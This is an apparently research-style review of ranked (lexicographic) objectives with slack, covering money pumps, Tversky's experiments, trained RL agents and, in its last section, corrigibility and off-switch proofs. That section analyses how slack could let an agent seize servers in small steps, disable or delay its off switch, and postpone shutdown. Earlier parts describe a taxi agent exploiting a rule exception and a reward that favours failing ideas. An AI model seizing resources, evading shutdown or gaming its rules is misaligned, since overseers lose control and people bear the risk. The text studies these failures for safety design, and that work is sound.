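An agent with cyclic preferences may repeatedly give something up only to end up where it started. Suppose it holds a and accepts a dealer's free offers to swap a for b, then b for c. The dealer then offers a in exchange for c and half a point of safety. The agent accepts again, because the trade would leave it with a safety score of 1.5, which is 1.1 more than c's. It now holds a again, but with half a point less safety than it started with.

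The fee reduces the safety of a, b and c equally, so the differences between them stay the same and the dealer can start again. After ten rounds the agent has lost 5 points on its top objective. The dealer could also take the fee in output, and at the third swap the agent would give up any amount of it, because safety alone decides that comparison.

In Tversky's version, a car buyer starts with a basic model at $2,089. Power steering raises the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible increase, and then a radio costs another $47 and power brakes another $64. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car and, looking at the $504 difference, would rather have the basic one.

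An agent that looks ahead might see where the swaps lead and refuse the first one. This reasoning, called backward induction, starts from the last choice and works back. It stops the simple pump, but *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) shows that other pumps still work. Earlier pumps of this type faced the objection that they required the agent to trust its future rationality even after acting irrationally. The paper addresses this objection with a type of pump in which backward induction always recommends a choice that ends the dealing.

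For a, b and c, such a pump could have three stages. The agent starts with a and can give up half a point of safety to keep it and end the dealing. If it declines, it can swap a for c and end the dealing. If it declines again, it can swap a for b. It would take b at the last stage, so at the second it would compare c with b and take c. At the first stage it therefore compares c with a at a reduced safety of 1.5, and gives up the half point. It could have kept a without losing any safety by declining all three offers.

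### Choosing from the whole menu

If all three options are available at once, pairwise comparison can't select one, because each option loses to another. Most algorithms with slack avoid this by comparing every option with the best one available. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) studies the same procedure in economics.

| Options available | Lowest safety that passes | Choice |
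|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | b |
| b, c | 0.2 | c |
| a, c | 1 | a |
| a, b, c | 1 | b |

The agent now makes a definite choice from all three options. But its choice between b and c depends on whether a is available, even though it does not choose a when all three are available. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing an option the agent would not choose leaves its choice unchanged.

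The change is a problem for a safety objective because it makes the choice less safe. Suppose a fault makes a robot's safest manoeuvre, a, unavailable. The robot was going to choose b, which is still available. But losing a lowers the cut-off enough to admit c, so the robot switches to c, which has a third of b's safety score.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices made by this procedure are still partly consistent. In any collection of menus, some option makes another irrelevant, meaning that removing the second from any menu containing both never changes the choice. In the example, a makes c irrelevant. If an agent using this procedure chooses x over y and x over z in pairs, it therefore cannot choose y from all three. But they also show that with enough criteria the procedure can produce any pattern of choices between pairs, including any cycle.

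Filtering the whole menu also does not stop the dealer, because the dealer can offer the options two at a time, and with only two options the filter is the same as the pairwise rule.

### Thresholds and independence

With a fixed threshold, the agent compares the capped scores strictly, so its preferences are complete and transitive and cannot form a cycle. They do, however, violate the independence axiom.

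An agent with a safety threshold of 0.5 chooses between two certain outcomes, (0.5, 1) and (1, 0), where the first number is safety and the second is output. Both count as 0.5 on safety, so the agent prefers (0.5, 1) for its higher output. If each outcome is instead mixed evenly with (0, 0), the expected scores become (0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Only the second meets the threshold, so the agent's preference reverses, even though both options were mixed with the same outcome.

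Slack fails the same test in the opposite direction. The agent prefers a to c because their safety differs by 1.6. Now suppose the agent gets its choice of a or c only if a fair coin lands tails, and gets some third option if it lands heads. This halves the expected difference in safety to 0.8, which is within the slack, so the agent chooses c.

A designer can avoid the reversal that the threshold causes by capping each outcome's score before taking the average. The mixtures then score (0.25, 0.5) and (0.25, 0), and the agent still prefers the one containing (0.5, 1). This rule satisfies Hausner's three axioms because it ranks lotteries by the expected values of fixed numbers. But if the cap applies to the total reward of a run, the agent must track the reward it has already collected.

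### How much continuity returns

Testing continuity requires three outcomes, here p with scores (1, 1), q with (1, 0) and r with (0, 0). A lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise has expected scores of (α, α), so an agent with a strict ranking prefers q to the lottery whenever α < 1.

An agent with a threshold of 0.5 on expected safety prefers the lottery to q whenever α is at least 0.5, because both then reach the threshold and the lottery has more output. The agent therefore accepts up to a 50% chance of r. If the safety score is the probability of avoiding an accident, the agent accepts a 50% chance of an accident for any gain in output, however small.

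Continuity requires a value of α at which the agent is indifferent, so accepting some risk is not enough. The threshold agent has no such value, because it strictly prefers the lottery at α = 0.5 and strictly prefers q at any lower value. By contrast, an agent that adds safety and output gives the lottery a score of 2α and q a score of 1, so it is indifferent at α = 0.5. If p's output fell to 0.5, the additive agent would accept a risk of only one third, while the threshold agent would still accept one half because its limit does not depend on the stakes.

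Below the threshold, the ranking is as strict as before. If p is instead (0.4, 1) and q is (0.4, 0), any risk of r lowers an expected safety score that is already too low, so the agent accepts none. Capping each outcome separately has a similar effect at every level. The agent's preferences satisfy independence, but it no longer accepts any risk of r to get p instead of q.

### Agents that commit to a plan

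One reply to the money pump is that a sensible agent chooses a whole plan and keeps to it. The dealer's three offers allow four plans: keep a, stop at b, stop at c, or accept all three offers and end with a again at a safety score of 1.5. With a slack of 1, the plan that ends with c fails the safety filter. Of the other three, stopping at b has the most output, so the agent swaps once and then refuses to trade.

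This reply rejects the assumption of decision-tree separability, which the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* defines as the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. An agent that refuses c because of its plan breaks this principle, since it would choose c over b if it faced the two without any history. *Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that such a resolute chooser cannot be exploited.

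But the agent needs to know the offers in advance, and it must not replan with fresh slack along the way. A simpler policy is to remember past trades and refuse any that would return the agent to an option it has already given up. In the example, this protects the agent from the fee but leaves it holding c, which is 1.6 points less safe than the option it started with.

Commitment also does not make the ranking satisfy independence. The plans may be lotteries, and whole-policy slack can still reverse the order of two plans when the same extra risk is added to both.

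### Tversky's experiment

Tversky tested whether people choose in cycles, using five gambles that each paid a stated sum with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number but its probability only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences and choose between neighbouring gambles by prize, but to choose between gambles a and e by probability.

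He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these cases statistically significant. One participant accurately described the rule he was using, but when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

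In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of the students, estimated how large a difference in ability each ignored, and built new profiles around that threshold. About 31% of the triples he examined were intransitive. A transitive model predicted 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%.

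In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) dispute the statistics, because majority choices can form a cycle even if every single choice comes from a consistent ranking. They imagine an adviser who teaches in three buildings and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching that day. Over time she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. With a test that allows for such changes in ranking, they found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of Tversky's eight participants. When they repeated the gambling experiment with 18 unscreened people and two additional sets of gambles, only one person showed significant violations. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found that very few people show the cycles predicted by the priority heuristic, a variant of the lexicographic semiorder.

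*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications and found more support for cyclic choice. A model that allows cycles fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions. But for about a fifth of all participants, a model that weighs differences against each other did better than one that ignores small differences. So some people probably do choose in cycles, but slack is not always the reason. When an algorithm compares pairs with slack, however, its cycles follow from that rule.

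### Whether exploitability matters

*Money-Pump Arguments* presents the standard view that cyclic preferences must be irrational because they leave a person open to blatant exploitation. According to Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), most but not all theorists consider it irrational to violate transitivity. *Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether being exploitable shows that an agent is irrational, partly because its own pump works only if the exploiter persists when the agent refuses.

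Tversky also doubted that his participants were irrational. Comparing options one criterion at a time saves effort and may approximate a person's true preferences very well. He wrote that people who use such shortcuts assume that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods", but he had designed his experiments to exploit them.

Manzini and Mariotti defend slack on similar grounds. Few house buyers who put price first would give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars, and only a fully rational person could combine all the relevant trade-offs into one score. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) adds that a strict ranking is unreasonable only when options differ slightly on the top criterion. If a designer's options are always far apart on that criterion, the designer can use a strict ranking and keep the preference coherent.

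How well these defences protect an artificial agent depends on who determines its options. An agent that trades or negotiates may meet people who try to exploit its slack, while a route planner faces roads that nobody arranged for that purpose. But the reversals caused by menus and mixtures can happen without an opponent. A fault can remove the safest action from the menu, and an action that risks a large loss of safety can fall within the slack if the loss is unlikely enough.

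## Whether trained agents keep to the ranking they are given

An agent can sacrifice a higher objective for a lower one because its slack permits the loss, or because it has learned the higher objective badly. In published experiments, poor learning seems to have caused most of the clear violations of the ranking, some of which occurred with no slack. Deliberate slack has had milder effects, but researchers have seldom tested several amounts of slack on the same task.

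An experimenter has to change the quality of learning and the slack one at a time to separate their effects on collisions. If collisions fall when the agent learns better with the same slack, poor learning caused some of them, and if they fall when only the slack shrinks, the slack was responsible.

### When the agent cannot learn the top objective

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues trained three agents to minimise a cost first and maximise a reward second. One used their lexicographic Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and the other two used their policy-gradient method. The researchers ran each agent ten times in each of three simulated tasks, alongside constrained agents that had preset cost targets.

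In the hardest task, the agent drives a car through an intersection with dense traffic. Each collision carries a penalty of 1, and reaching the destination gives a reward of 10. None of the agents learned to avoid collisions, and all collided about as often as an agent that acts at random. Their rewards still rose during training, and one of the ranked agents received roughly as much reward as ordinary agents trained without a ranking.

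Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agents at least optimised the second objective. A designer who put safety first might disagree. If the Q-learning agent has not learned which actions lead to collisions, its safety estimates for all of them are probably close together, so most actions pass the filter and the agent chooses among them by reward. A policy-gradient agent has a similar problem, because if changes to its policy don't seem to affect collisions, none of them counts as a loss of safety. In both cases the agent behaves as if its slack were very large, whatever value the designer chose.

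An earlier driving study separates learning from ranking more clearly. In 2018, Li and Czarnecki trained a simulated car with four objectives, in order of priority: ruling out impossible lane changes, avoiding collisions, following traffic rules, and seeking speed and comfort. Neural networks learned the two middle objectives, and hand-written rules covered the others.

They trained two versions with this ranking. The first used one network to judge the safety of the whole scene. The second estimated the danger from each nearby vehicle separately, for up to 32 vehicles, and took the worst estimate. A third version learned from a weighted sum of the same rewards instead. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test episodes in which each kind of violation occurred.

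| Car | Collision | Failure to yield | Wrong lane for a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked, one safety estimate | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, separate estimates for each vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Better safety estimates cut collisions by two thirds without changing the ranking, so poor learning probably caused most of the first version's collisions. The second version also learned about six times faster, measured in training steps. It collided in 3.5% of episodes on a ring road it had not been trained on.

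Slack may explain some of the remaining collisions. During training it was 0.2, and the penalty for a collision or a dangerous approach was 1. A single decision could therefore raise the chance of the penalty by 20 percentage points and still pass the filter. Li and Czarnecki adjusted the slack by hand before the test, so it may have differed between the two versions.

The comparison with the weighted sum is weaker evidence for ranking. Li and Czarnecki tried several sets of weights without much improvement, but they acknowledge that a good set might exist. The car trained on the weighted sum had a low collision rate for a while during training, but only because it stopped abruptly in the middle of the road and waited for all the traffic to clear.

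### Agents that protect the top objective

The second task of Skalse and colleagues is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares. The agent earns more by reaching the goal quickly and pays a cost for entering an unsafe square. At each step, it has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction instead of the one it chose. The Q-learning agent was the safest in this task, but it earned no reward.

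This may be what the ranking requires. If the route to the goal passes near unsafe squares, the agent risks slipping onto one on every trip, so staying away has a lower expected cost. The slack was 5% of the best Q-value for cost, so it shrinks as that cost does. If the agent can bring its expected cost close to zero by staying away from the unsafe squares, the slack is close to zero too, and the ranking is almost strict. However, the agent may instead have failed to learn the way to the goal.

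The two policy-gradient agents were less safe than the Q-learning agent on this grid, but they earned the most reward of any agent with a ranking or a constraint. The agent that earned nothing still did better than both under a strict ranking, because safety comes before any amount of reward.

In the third task, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. All three ranked agents learned fairly safe policies. The Q-learning agent earned about as much reward as ordinary agents, while the policy-gradient agents incurred less cost but earned less reward. The Q-learning agent was therefore the least cautious of the three here, although it was the most cautious in another task.

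In 2023, Rietz and colleagues tested whether an agent keeps its skill on the top objective when it starts to learn a lower one. They used four methods to train agents to avoid an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U, and all four worked almost perfectly. These agents then learned to reach a goal on the far side, while agents trained with two other methods learned both objectives at once. Only the agent with a per-decision filter kept its collisions at zero. The other agents that had first learned to avoid the obstacle lost some of that skill, and some of the agents that collided did so to reach the goal faster.

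One of the agents that failed used the same test as the filter, but it penalized forbidden actions instead of banning them. The filter's mathematical definition gives a forbidden action a value of minus infinity, so no gain on the second objective can make up for it.

The filter agent scored lower on reaching the goal than some of the agents that collided. Before it adapted to the combined task, it also sometimes got stuck in the hollow of the obstacle, because it headed for the goal but could not drive through the wall. Further training on stored data taught it to back out and go around. Rietz and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm with nine controls. The arm moved around a forbidden region, but it went through the region when controlled by an agent that added the values of the two objectives.

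These results depend on a slack that the designer picks by hand. Rietz and colleagues suggest examining the Q-values in a few key states and choosing a slack that excludes the undesired actions. This works if the designer already knows which actions are undesired in those states, but the same slack may admit an undesired action in a state nobody examined.

Agents may also break the ranking while they are learning. Skalse and colleagues promise a safe policy only at the end of training. Li and Czarnecki limit the problem by restricting the car's exploration for a lower objective to actions that are acceptable under the higher ones. This helps once the car has learned the higher objectives, but early in training its estimates of which actions are acceptable are poor.

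### What deliberate slack changes

Skalse and colleagues also trained the Q-learning agent on the cart task with slacks from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2, and found that performance changed fairly gradually. A designer could therefore tune the slack on this task by measuring the loss, which is not possible in the stop-button example because of the sudden jump. Performance may change less gradually on other tasks.

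Alcaraz's 2026 taxi experiments compare a strict agent with one that has slack. The taxi moves on a ten-by-ten grid, where it has to collect a passenger and take them to a building. The rules forbid driving on the pavement and, with exceptions, speeding and stopping on the road. The agents trained for two million steps, with avoiding violations ranked above reward.

On one map, the agent can take a shortcut across a small patch of pavement. The strict agent did not take it, but the agent with a slack of 1 did, committing one violation and earning more reward. Alcaraz had set the slack to tolerate one violation, so this was the intended result. The map may have helped keep the total to one, since a slack of 1 at every decision does not by itself prevent a second violation later.

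The same experiments show that an agent can obey a strict ranking and still behave in a way its designer does not want. One exception lets the taxi speed if it has a passenger in the evening, because it then counts as late. On a map where waiting for the passenger carried no penalty, the taxi delayed the pickup until evening so that it could drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The taxi committed no violation, so reducing the slack would not change its behaviour. The designer would have to change the rules or how violations are counted.

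### A maze that defeats thresholds and slack

Some failures come from the filter and would remain even if the agent learned every value exactly. Tercan and Prabhu showed this in 2024 with a small maze. The agent starts at the bottom of the middle column and the goal is at the top, with a bad square between them. The agent can cross the bad square and reach the goal in two steps, or go around it through the right-hand column in four. The top-ranked objective is to reach the goal, which earns a reward of 1, and the second is to avoid the bad square. A sensible agent would go around and then enter the goal.

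Suppose γ is 0.99. With a threshold of 1, only the final step into the goal is good enough, so the agent keeps maximising the top objective everywhere else, takes the shortest route and crosses the bad square. With a threshold of 0.97, the detour is good enough, but so is standing still next to the goal, which is worth 0.99, and the agent then has no reason to go in.

Slack fails for a similar reason, since no single value works both at the start and next to the goal. At the start, the short route is worth 0.99 and the detour about 0.970, so the slack must be at least 0.0197 to allow the detour. Next to the goal, entering is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0.99, so the slack must be below 0.01 to make the agent enter.

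Tercan and Prabhu calculate that both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, which is far lower than the values designers normally use. Even a γ that low would not be enough. With γ = 0.5, a slack of 0.4 allows the detour, which lowers the value by 0.375, and rules out standing still next to the goal, which lowers it by 0.5. But it also lets the agent stop in the bottom right corner, where standing still lowers the value by only 0.125 because the goal is further away.

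The second objective does not break the tie, because standing still and moving on both avoid the bad square. An agent that breaks such ties at random would eventually reach the goal. One that always picks the same action might never arrive, because the slack that allows a small delay once also allows it at every step, as with the stop button.

A longer maze has four rows of bad squares between the start and the goal. Squares in the first and last rows carry a penalty of 5, and squares in the middle two carry a penalty of 4. Going around any row takes two extra steps. Per-decision slack cannot produce the reasonable plan of avoiding the two worst rows and crossing the other two. The detour around the last row lowers the top objective by about 0.0197, while the detour around the first lowers it by only 0.0182, because discounting reduces the effect of delays that are further from the goal.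 Any slack that permits the last detour therefore permits all four, and the agent avoids every bad square.

Whole-policy slack can produce the plan. Measured from the start, two detours reduce the value of reaching the goal by 0.036 and three reduce it by 0.053. With a slack of 0.04, an agent that does not randomise can take at most two detours, and it would take them on the two worst rows.

Tercan and Prabhu first tried to repair the filter by switching to the SARSA update, so that the agent's value estimates would no longer assume perfect behavior later. The policy then oscillated constantly. SARSA normally converges only if the agent ends up choosing the action with the highest learned value, and an agent with a threshold is designed to sometimes choose another. Theorem 1 avoids the conflict by requiring a slack too small to admit a worse action.

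Another fix let the agent use the top objective again to break ties between actions that were equally good on the second. This required a tolerance for the second objective too, and success depended heavily on the values of both tolerances.

### Adjusting the policy instead of filtering actions

Tercan and Prabhu then dropped filtering and adjusted the policy's parameters directly. Their algorithm finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and computes the direction that improves it fastest. It then turns that direction until moving along it would also slightly improve every higher-ranked objective. If it cannot find such a direction, it stops. An optional rule lets the agent give up any surplus above a higher objective's threshold to improve the next one.

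Tests of the method used two maze tasks, with ten training runs on each. In the first task, avoiding bad squares ranks above arriving quickly, and 7 of the 10 runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes. In the second, reaching the goal ranks above avoiding bad squares, as in the maze where the filter fails, and only 4 of the 10 runs succeeded. The method can therefore learn policies that per-decision filtering misses, but it does so unreliably. The runs differed only in their random seed, so the failures came from learning and not from the thresholds.

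The angle by which the direction must point uphill also matters. Tercan and Prabhu tested several angles on a task in which the agent walks down a branching tree to one of 32 fruits, each with scores for six nutrients. The agent learned to find the desired fruit with the right angle but failed with an angle of zero. Thresholded Q-learning also failed, which suggests that long rankings may be especially hard for it.

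Skalse and colleagues found that learning time grows less than proportionally with the number of objectives, in randomly generated MDPs with 256 or 512 states. But they measured learning time by how soon the agent's rewards became stable, which can happen even when the agent has settled on the wrong policy.

*LPPG-RL* provides the clearest evidence that an agent can violate its ranking even with no slack. Its agents move around a map with four ranked objectives: stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle, reach one goal and then reach another. Each method was trained ten times for a million steps. The table shows the average scores. The best possible score is 100 for the boundary and 0 for the obstacle.

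| Method | Boundary | Obstacle | Higher-ranked goal | Lower-ranked goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| Skalse and colleagues (policy gradient) | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| *LPPG-RL* without its scheduler | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| *LPPG-RL* | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

In the third row, the agent did much better on the lower-ranked goal than on the higher-ranked one, although its slack was zero. When the researchers swapped the two goals, the agent again did better on the lower-ranked one, by 612 to 258. They trace the problem to early training, when the agent visits only a few places and its estimates of how a change would affect the higher-ranked goal are unreliable. It then accepts changes that harm that goal, spends more time near the lower-ranked one and collects even less data about the higher-ranked one.

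The proposed solution is a scheduler that picks a random position in the ranking at each update and trains the agent to improve the objective at that position, ignoring the objectives below it. Each objective therefore gets its own share of the training. With the scheduler, the higher-ranked objective again scored better than the lower-ranked one, whichever way the two were ordered.

The comparison with older methods is less clear because it depends on how one scores the results. On a strict comparison, the method of Skalse and colleagues wins, with 100 on the boundary against 96 for the full *LPPG-RL* method, although the Skalse agents also run into the obstacle. *LPPG-RL* attributes similar lost points on the boundary to random exploration and counts that objective as complete. This is reasonable, but it allows a tolerance in evaluation after setting the slack to zero in training. Even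 with a tolerance of 4 on the boundary, Tercan and Prabhu's method would beat the full method on the higher-ranked goal, by 631 to 587, so the full method comes first only if both of those scores count as good enough.

The older methods may also have suffered from poorly chosen settings, since *LPPG-RL* describes them as hard to tune. On a simpler map with one goal, the full method was the only one that reliably avoided the obstacle. It scored 427 for reaching the goal, while the others scored 704 to 740.

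The scheduler may also weaken the top objective. In a test with a simulated humanoid, the ranking put staying upright first, moving forward second and saving energy third. The researchers compared five runs of the ranked agent with five runs of one that maximised a weighted sum with the standard weights.

| Agent | Staying upright | Moving forward | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 571 | 62 | 27 |
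| Ranked, zero slack | 543 | 108 | 16 |

The ranked agent scored 5% lower on its top objective and did much better on both lower ones. At the standard 5 points per step, it stayed upright for about 109 steps on average, compared with 114 for the other agent. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. But *LPPG-RL* attributes it mainly to the scheduler, which devotes only part of the training to staying upright. If so, the way the scheduler divided the training lowered the agent's score on its top objective, even though the designer allowed no loss.

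### A ranked reward for a language model

Language models can also be trained on ranked criteria. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas and scores the ideas against a nine-item checklist. Five items are primary (grounding, feasibility, problem, risk and method) and the other four are secondary.

The checklist scores are combined into a single reward. If an idea meets at least four of the primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of primary and secondary criteria it meets. This is meant to give the model useful feedback early in training, then stop the secondary criteria from diluting the primary ones.

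*EvoIdeator* calls this reward lexicographic, but the formula can reverse the ranking. The table shows the reward for four ideas, assuming each item scores 0 or 1.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |

The highest possible reward is 7, for an idea that fails two primary criteria. An idea that meets all nine criteria gets only 5, the same as one that meets a single primary criterion and all the secondary ones. A model that learned to maximise this reward would therefore produce ideas that fail two primary criteria. Unlike the failures in driving and navigation, this violation would become more likely as the model learned better.

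A weighted sum would avoid the problem. With 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one, an idea that meets all five primary criteria scores at least 25, while one that misses a primary criterion scores at most 24. Any primary weight above 4 preserves the ranking, because the secondary criteria add at most 4 points. The secondary criteria would also still count among ideas that meet all the primary ones, whereas under the published formula they stop counting once an idea meets four primary criteria.

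## Whether ranked objectives limit instrumental behaviour once slack is allowed

Slack can allow instrumental behaviour even in an agent that learns every value correctly and follows its ranking exactly. The ranking blocks an act such as taking over a computer or disabling an off switch only when the act lowers the top objective's value by more than the slack. Otherwise, lower objectives determine the choice, and such acts help with almost any of them. The effect of slack also depends on which objective ranks first, since an agent that ranks safety first can give up some safety to do its task better, while one that ranks the task first can give up some performance to do less harm.

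### The case for a separate safety objective

An agent whose only goal is to win at chess might take control of other computers to improve its play slightly. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues take this example from Omohundro in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), and conclude that building general-purpose AI to maximise a single measure of utility is inherently risky. In 2018, Vamplew and other researchers had proposed giving agents explicit safety objectives alongside their main task. In an online discussion, Vamplew says that general AI built with reinforcement learning needs several objectives to have any chance of being aligned with human interests.

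The impact objective in the 2021 work measures how far the environment is from its starting state. After each step, the agent receives the change in this measure as a reward. These changes add up to the difference between the start and the end, so an agent that undoes its effects loses nothing overall. The designer does not have to list harmful acts. If impact ranks strictly above chess, no number of won games can outweigh a lasting takeover that the measure registers.

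In one test, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move. Its impact score is −1 while any door is open.

| Route | Moves | Task reward | Final impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the doors, leaving them open | 6 | 44 | −1 |
| Through the doors, closing them behind | 8 | 42 | 0 |
| Around the doors | 10 | 40 | 0 |

An agent that maximises only the task reward leaves the doors open, while one that strictly ranks impact first closes them. Allowing any slack below 1 doesn't change this, but with a slack of 1 the agent leaves the doors open to save two moves.

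Vamplew and colleagues compared several agents with ranked objectives and thresholds to an ordinary Q-learning agent. They scored all the agents on desired behaviour, using a measure the agents never received, which in this test deducts 10 for an open door. The ranked agents could learn good compromises. But some stopped doing anything useful during training, because random exploration made every action that would finish the task look too risky. Noise in the Q-values also disturbed the ranked agents' choices, a problem that leads other designers to add slack.

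The impact measure counts only lasting changes, so even under a strict ranking, an agent could take over a computer in the middle of a game and release it before the end without penalty.

### Obedience through large weights

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, seeks a proof that an agent will be corrigible, or let people correct it or shut it down. In the basic model, an agent with a task can disable its off switch and act, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. It receives five scores, in order of importance: deference (waiting for approval), keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact, and success at the task.

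Nayebi calls the design lexicographic, but the agent maximises a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. Every score has fixed limits, so large enough weights can preserve the order, as they would for the language model's checklist in the previous section. The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅,

where the task score lies between −B and B, and |c| is the mildest impact penalty that the guarantee covers. Nayebi proves that for a single decision the best policy then always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has no impact.

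Suppose B = 1 and |c| = 0.1. The weights 200, 150, 101, 100 and 1 then meet all the conditions. Acting without approval lowers the deference score from 1 to −1, which reduces the weighted total by 400 points, while the task score can add back at most 2. This protects well against a large temptation, because the task score is bounded however high the stakes are.

A large enough task gain can still outweigh a small risk. Suppose the person has approved several actions, and one of them lowers the chance that the off switch works by 0.001. This action lowers the switch score by 0.15 points and the impact score by at most 0.1, so a task gain above 0.25 outweighs the loss. The theorem excludes such an action by assuming that every impact penalty is at least 0.1. To cover a penalty of 0.001, the designer would have to raise α₄ above 2,000.

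The agent also has to learn its scores, so Nayebi proves a second result that allows for error. The probability of a failure (acting without approval, shutting down unasked, lying or having an impact) is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(planning error + 4 × scoring error),

where the margins Δ measure how comfortably the weights meet the three conditions. In the example, the margins are 96, 100 and 8. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% with perfect planning, the agent's estimate of its total score may be wrong by at most 0.017, on a scale that runs from −552 to 302.

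The version for many rounds of decisions is much more restrictive. Each margin must also exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for impact, Δ₃ = |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅, is smaller than α₄, while M is larger than 4α₄ because α₁, α₂ and α₃ all exceed α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward two steps away then counts for less than 1.3% of its value. Widening the gaps between the weights, as Nayebi suggests when γ is close to 1, cannot satisfy this condition, because M grows with the weights.

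Even when γ is small enough, the limit on failures weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the formula multiplies the error by about 1.1 billion. A violation t rounds from now lowers the total by only γᵗ times its penalty, so a plan can be almost optimal and still contain a late violation. Whole-policy slack with discounting has the same weakness. The proof therefore gives little reason to trust agents that plan far ahead, which have the most to gain from instrumental acts.

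### How small risks pass the filter

Nayebi's weights count small risks against an action, whereas per-decision slack ignores them up to a limit. Suppose the top objective is to avoid a harm that scores −100, and the slack is 0.1. An act with a 0.1% chance of causing the harm lowers the expected score by 0.1, so it passes the filter. The agent will take that risk for any gain on the lower objective, however small.

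The same act passes again at the next decision. If the agent takes this risk 1,000 times, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 100 decisions the chance is about 10%, and after 5,000 it is over 99%. To keep the chance at 1% over 1,000 decisions, the designer would have to limit the risk per decision to about 0.001%, which requires a slack of 0.001.

The filter can reject one large act but allow the same thing to be done in small steps. Suppose the chess agent can take over servers, and each takeover has an independent 0.1% chance of shutting down a hospital. Seizing 1,000 servers in one act has a 63% chance of causing this harm, so the expected penalty is at least 63 and the filter rejects the act. Seizing them one at a time adds an expected penalty of only 0.1 per decision, so the filter allows every step. The planner calculates the Q-values for chess by looking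 ahead through all the permitted actions, so it finds the thousand-step route on its own. As with the stop button, the Q-values for safety don't reflect the accumulated risk.

Deriving the slack from a total budget does not solve this if the budget uses discounted values. With γ = 0.99, Wray and colleagues' rule turns a budget of 10 into a per-decision slack of 0.1. A budget of 10 looks like a 10% chance of a harm that scores 100. But a harm at the 500th decision counts for only 0.66 after discounting, so the agent stays within its budget while running a 63% risk of harm over 1,000 decisions. The people affected would care about a late harm about as much as an early one.

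An instrumental act can also be an omission, as when the agent with the stop button keeps putting off its own shutdown.

### When the task ranks first

When the order is reversed, so that the task ranks first and avoiding side effects second, slack allows the agent to show restraint. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) considers agents whose models leave out details that seemed irrelevant to the task. An agent that plans with such a model may do damage that its designer never thought to penalise. The paper ranks the objectives in this order, with whole-policy slack on the task.

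The agent collects information about side effects after deployment, learns to predict the penalties in situations it has not encountered, and then replans within the slack. The study compared five sources of information.

| Source | How the agent learns about side effects |
|---|---|
| Random queries | It asks about randomly chosen actions and receives the exact penalty |
| Approval | A person approves or rejects randomly chosen actions, either strictly or only when the effect is severe |
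| Corrections | A person watches it work, stops it at an unacceptable action and names a better one |
| Demonstrations | It compares a few human runs with its own policy and counts every difference as a side effect |
| Exploration | It takes random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and observes the penalties |

An agent that learns from approval, corrections or demonstrations is not given the size of the penalty, so it penalizes every unacceptable action equally. If a person rejects only severe effects, the agent assigns no penalty to mild ones and has no reason to use its slack to avoid them. After a demonstration, it can wrongly treat a harmless action as unacceptable merely because the person did something else. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein reported in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) that different kinds of feedback introduce different biases.

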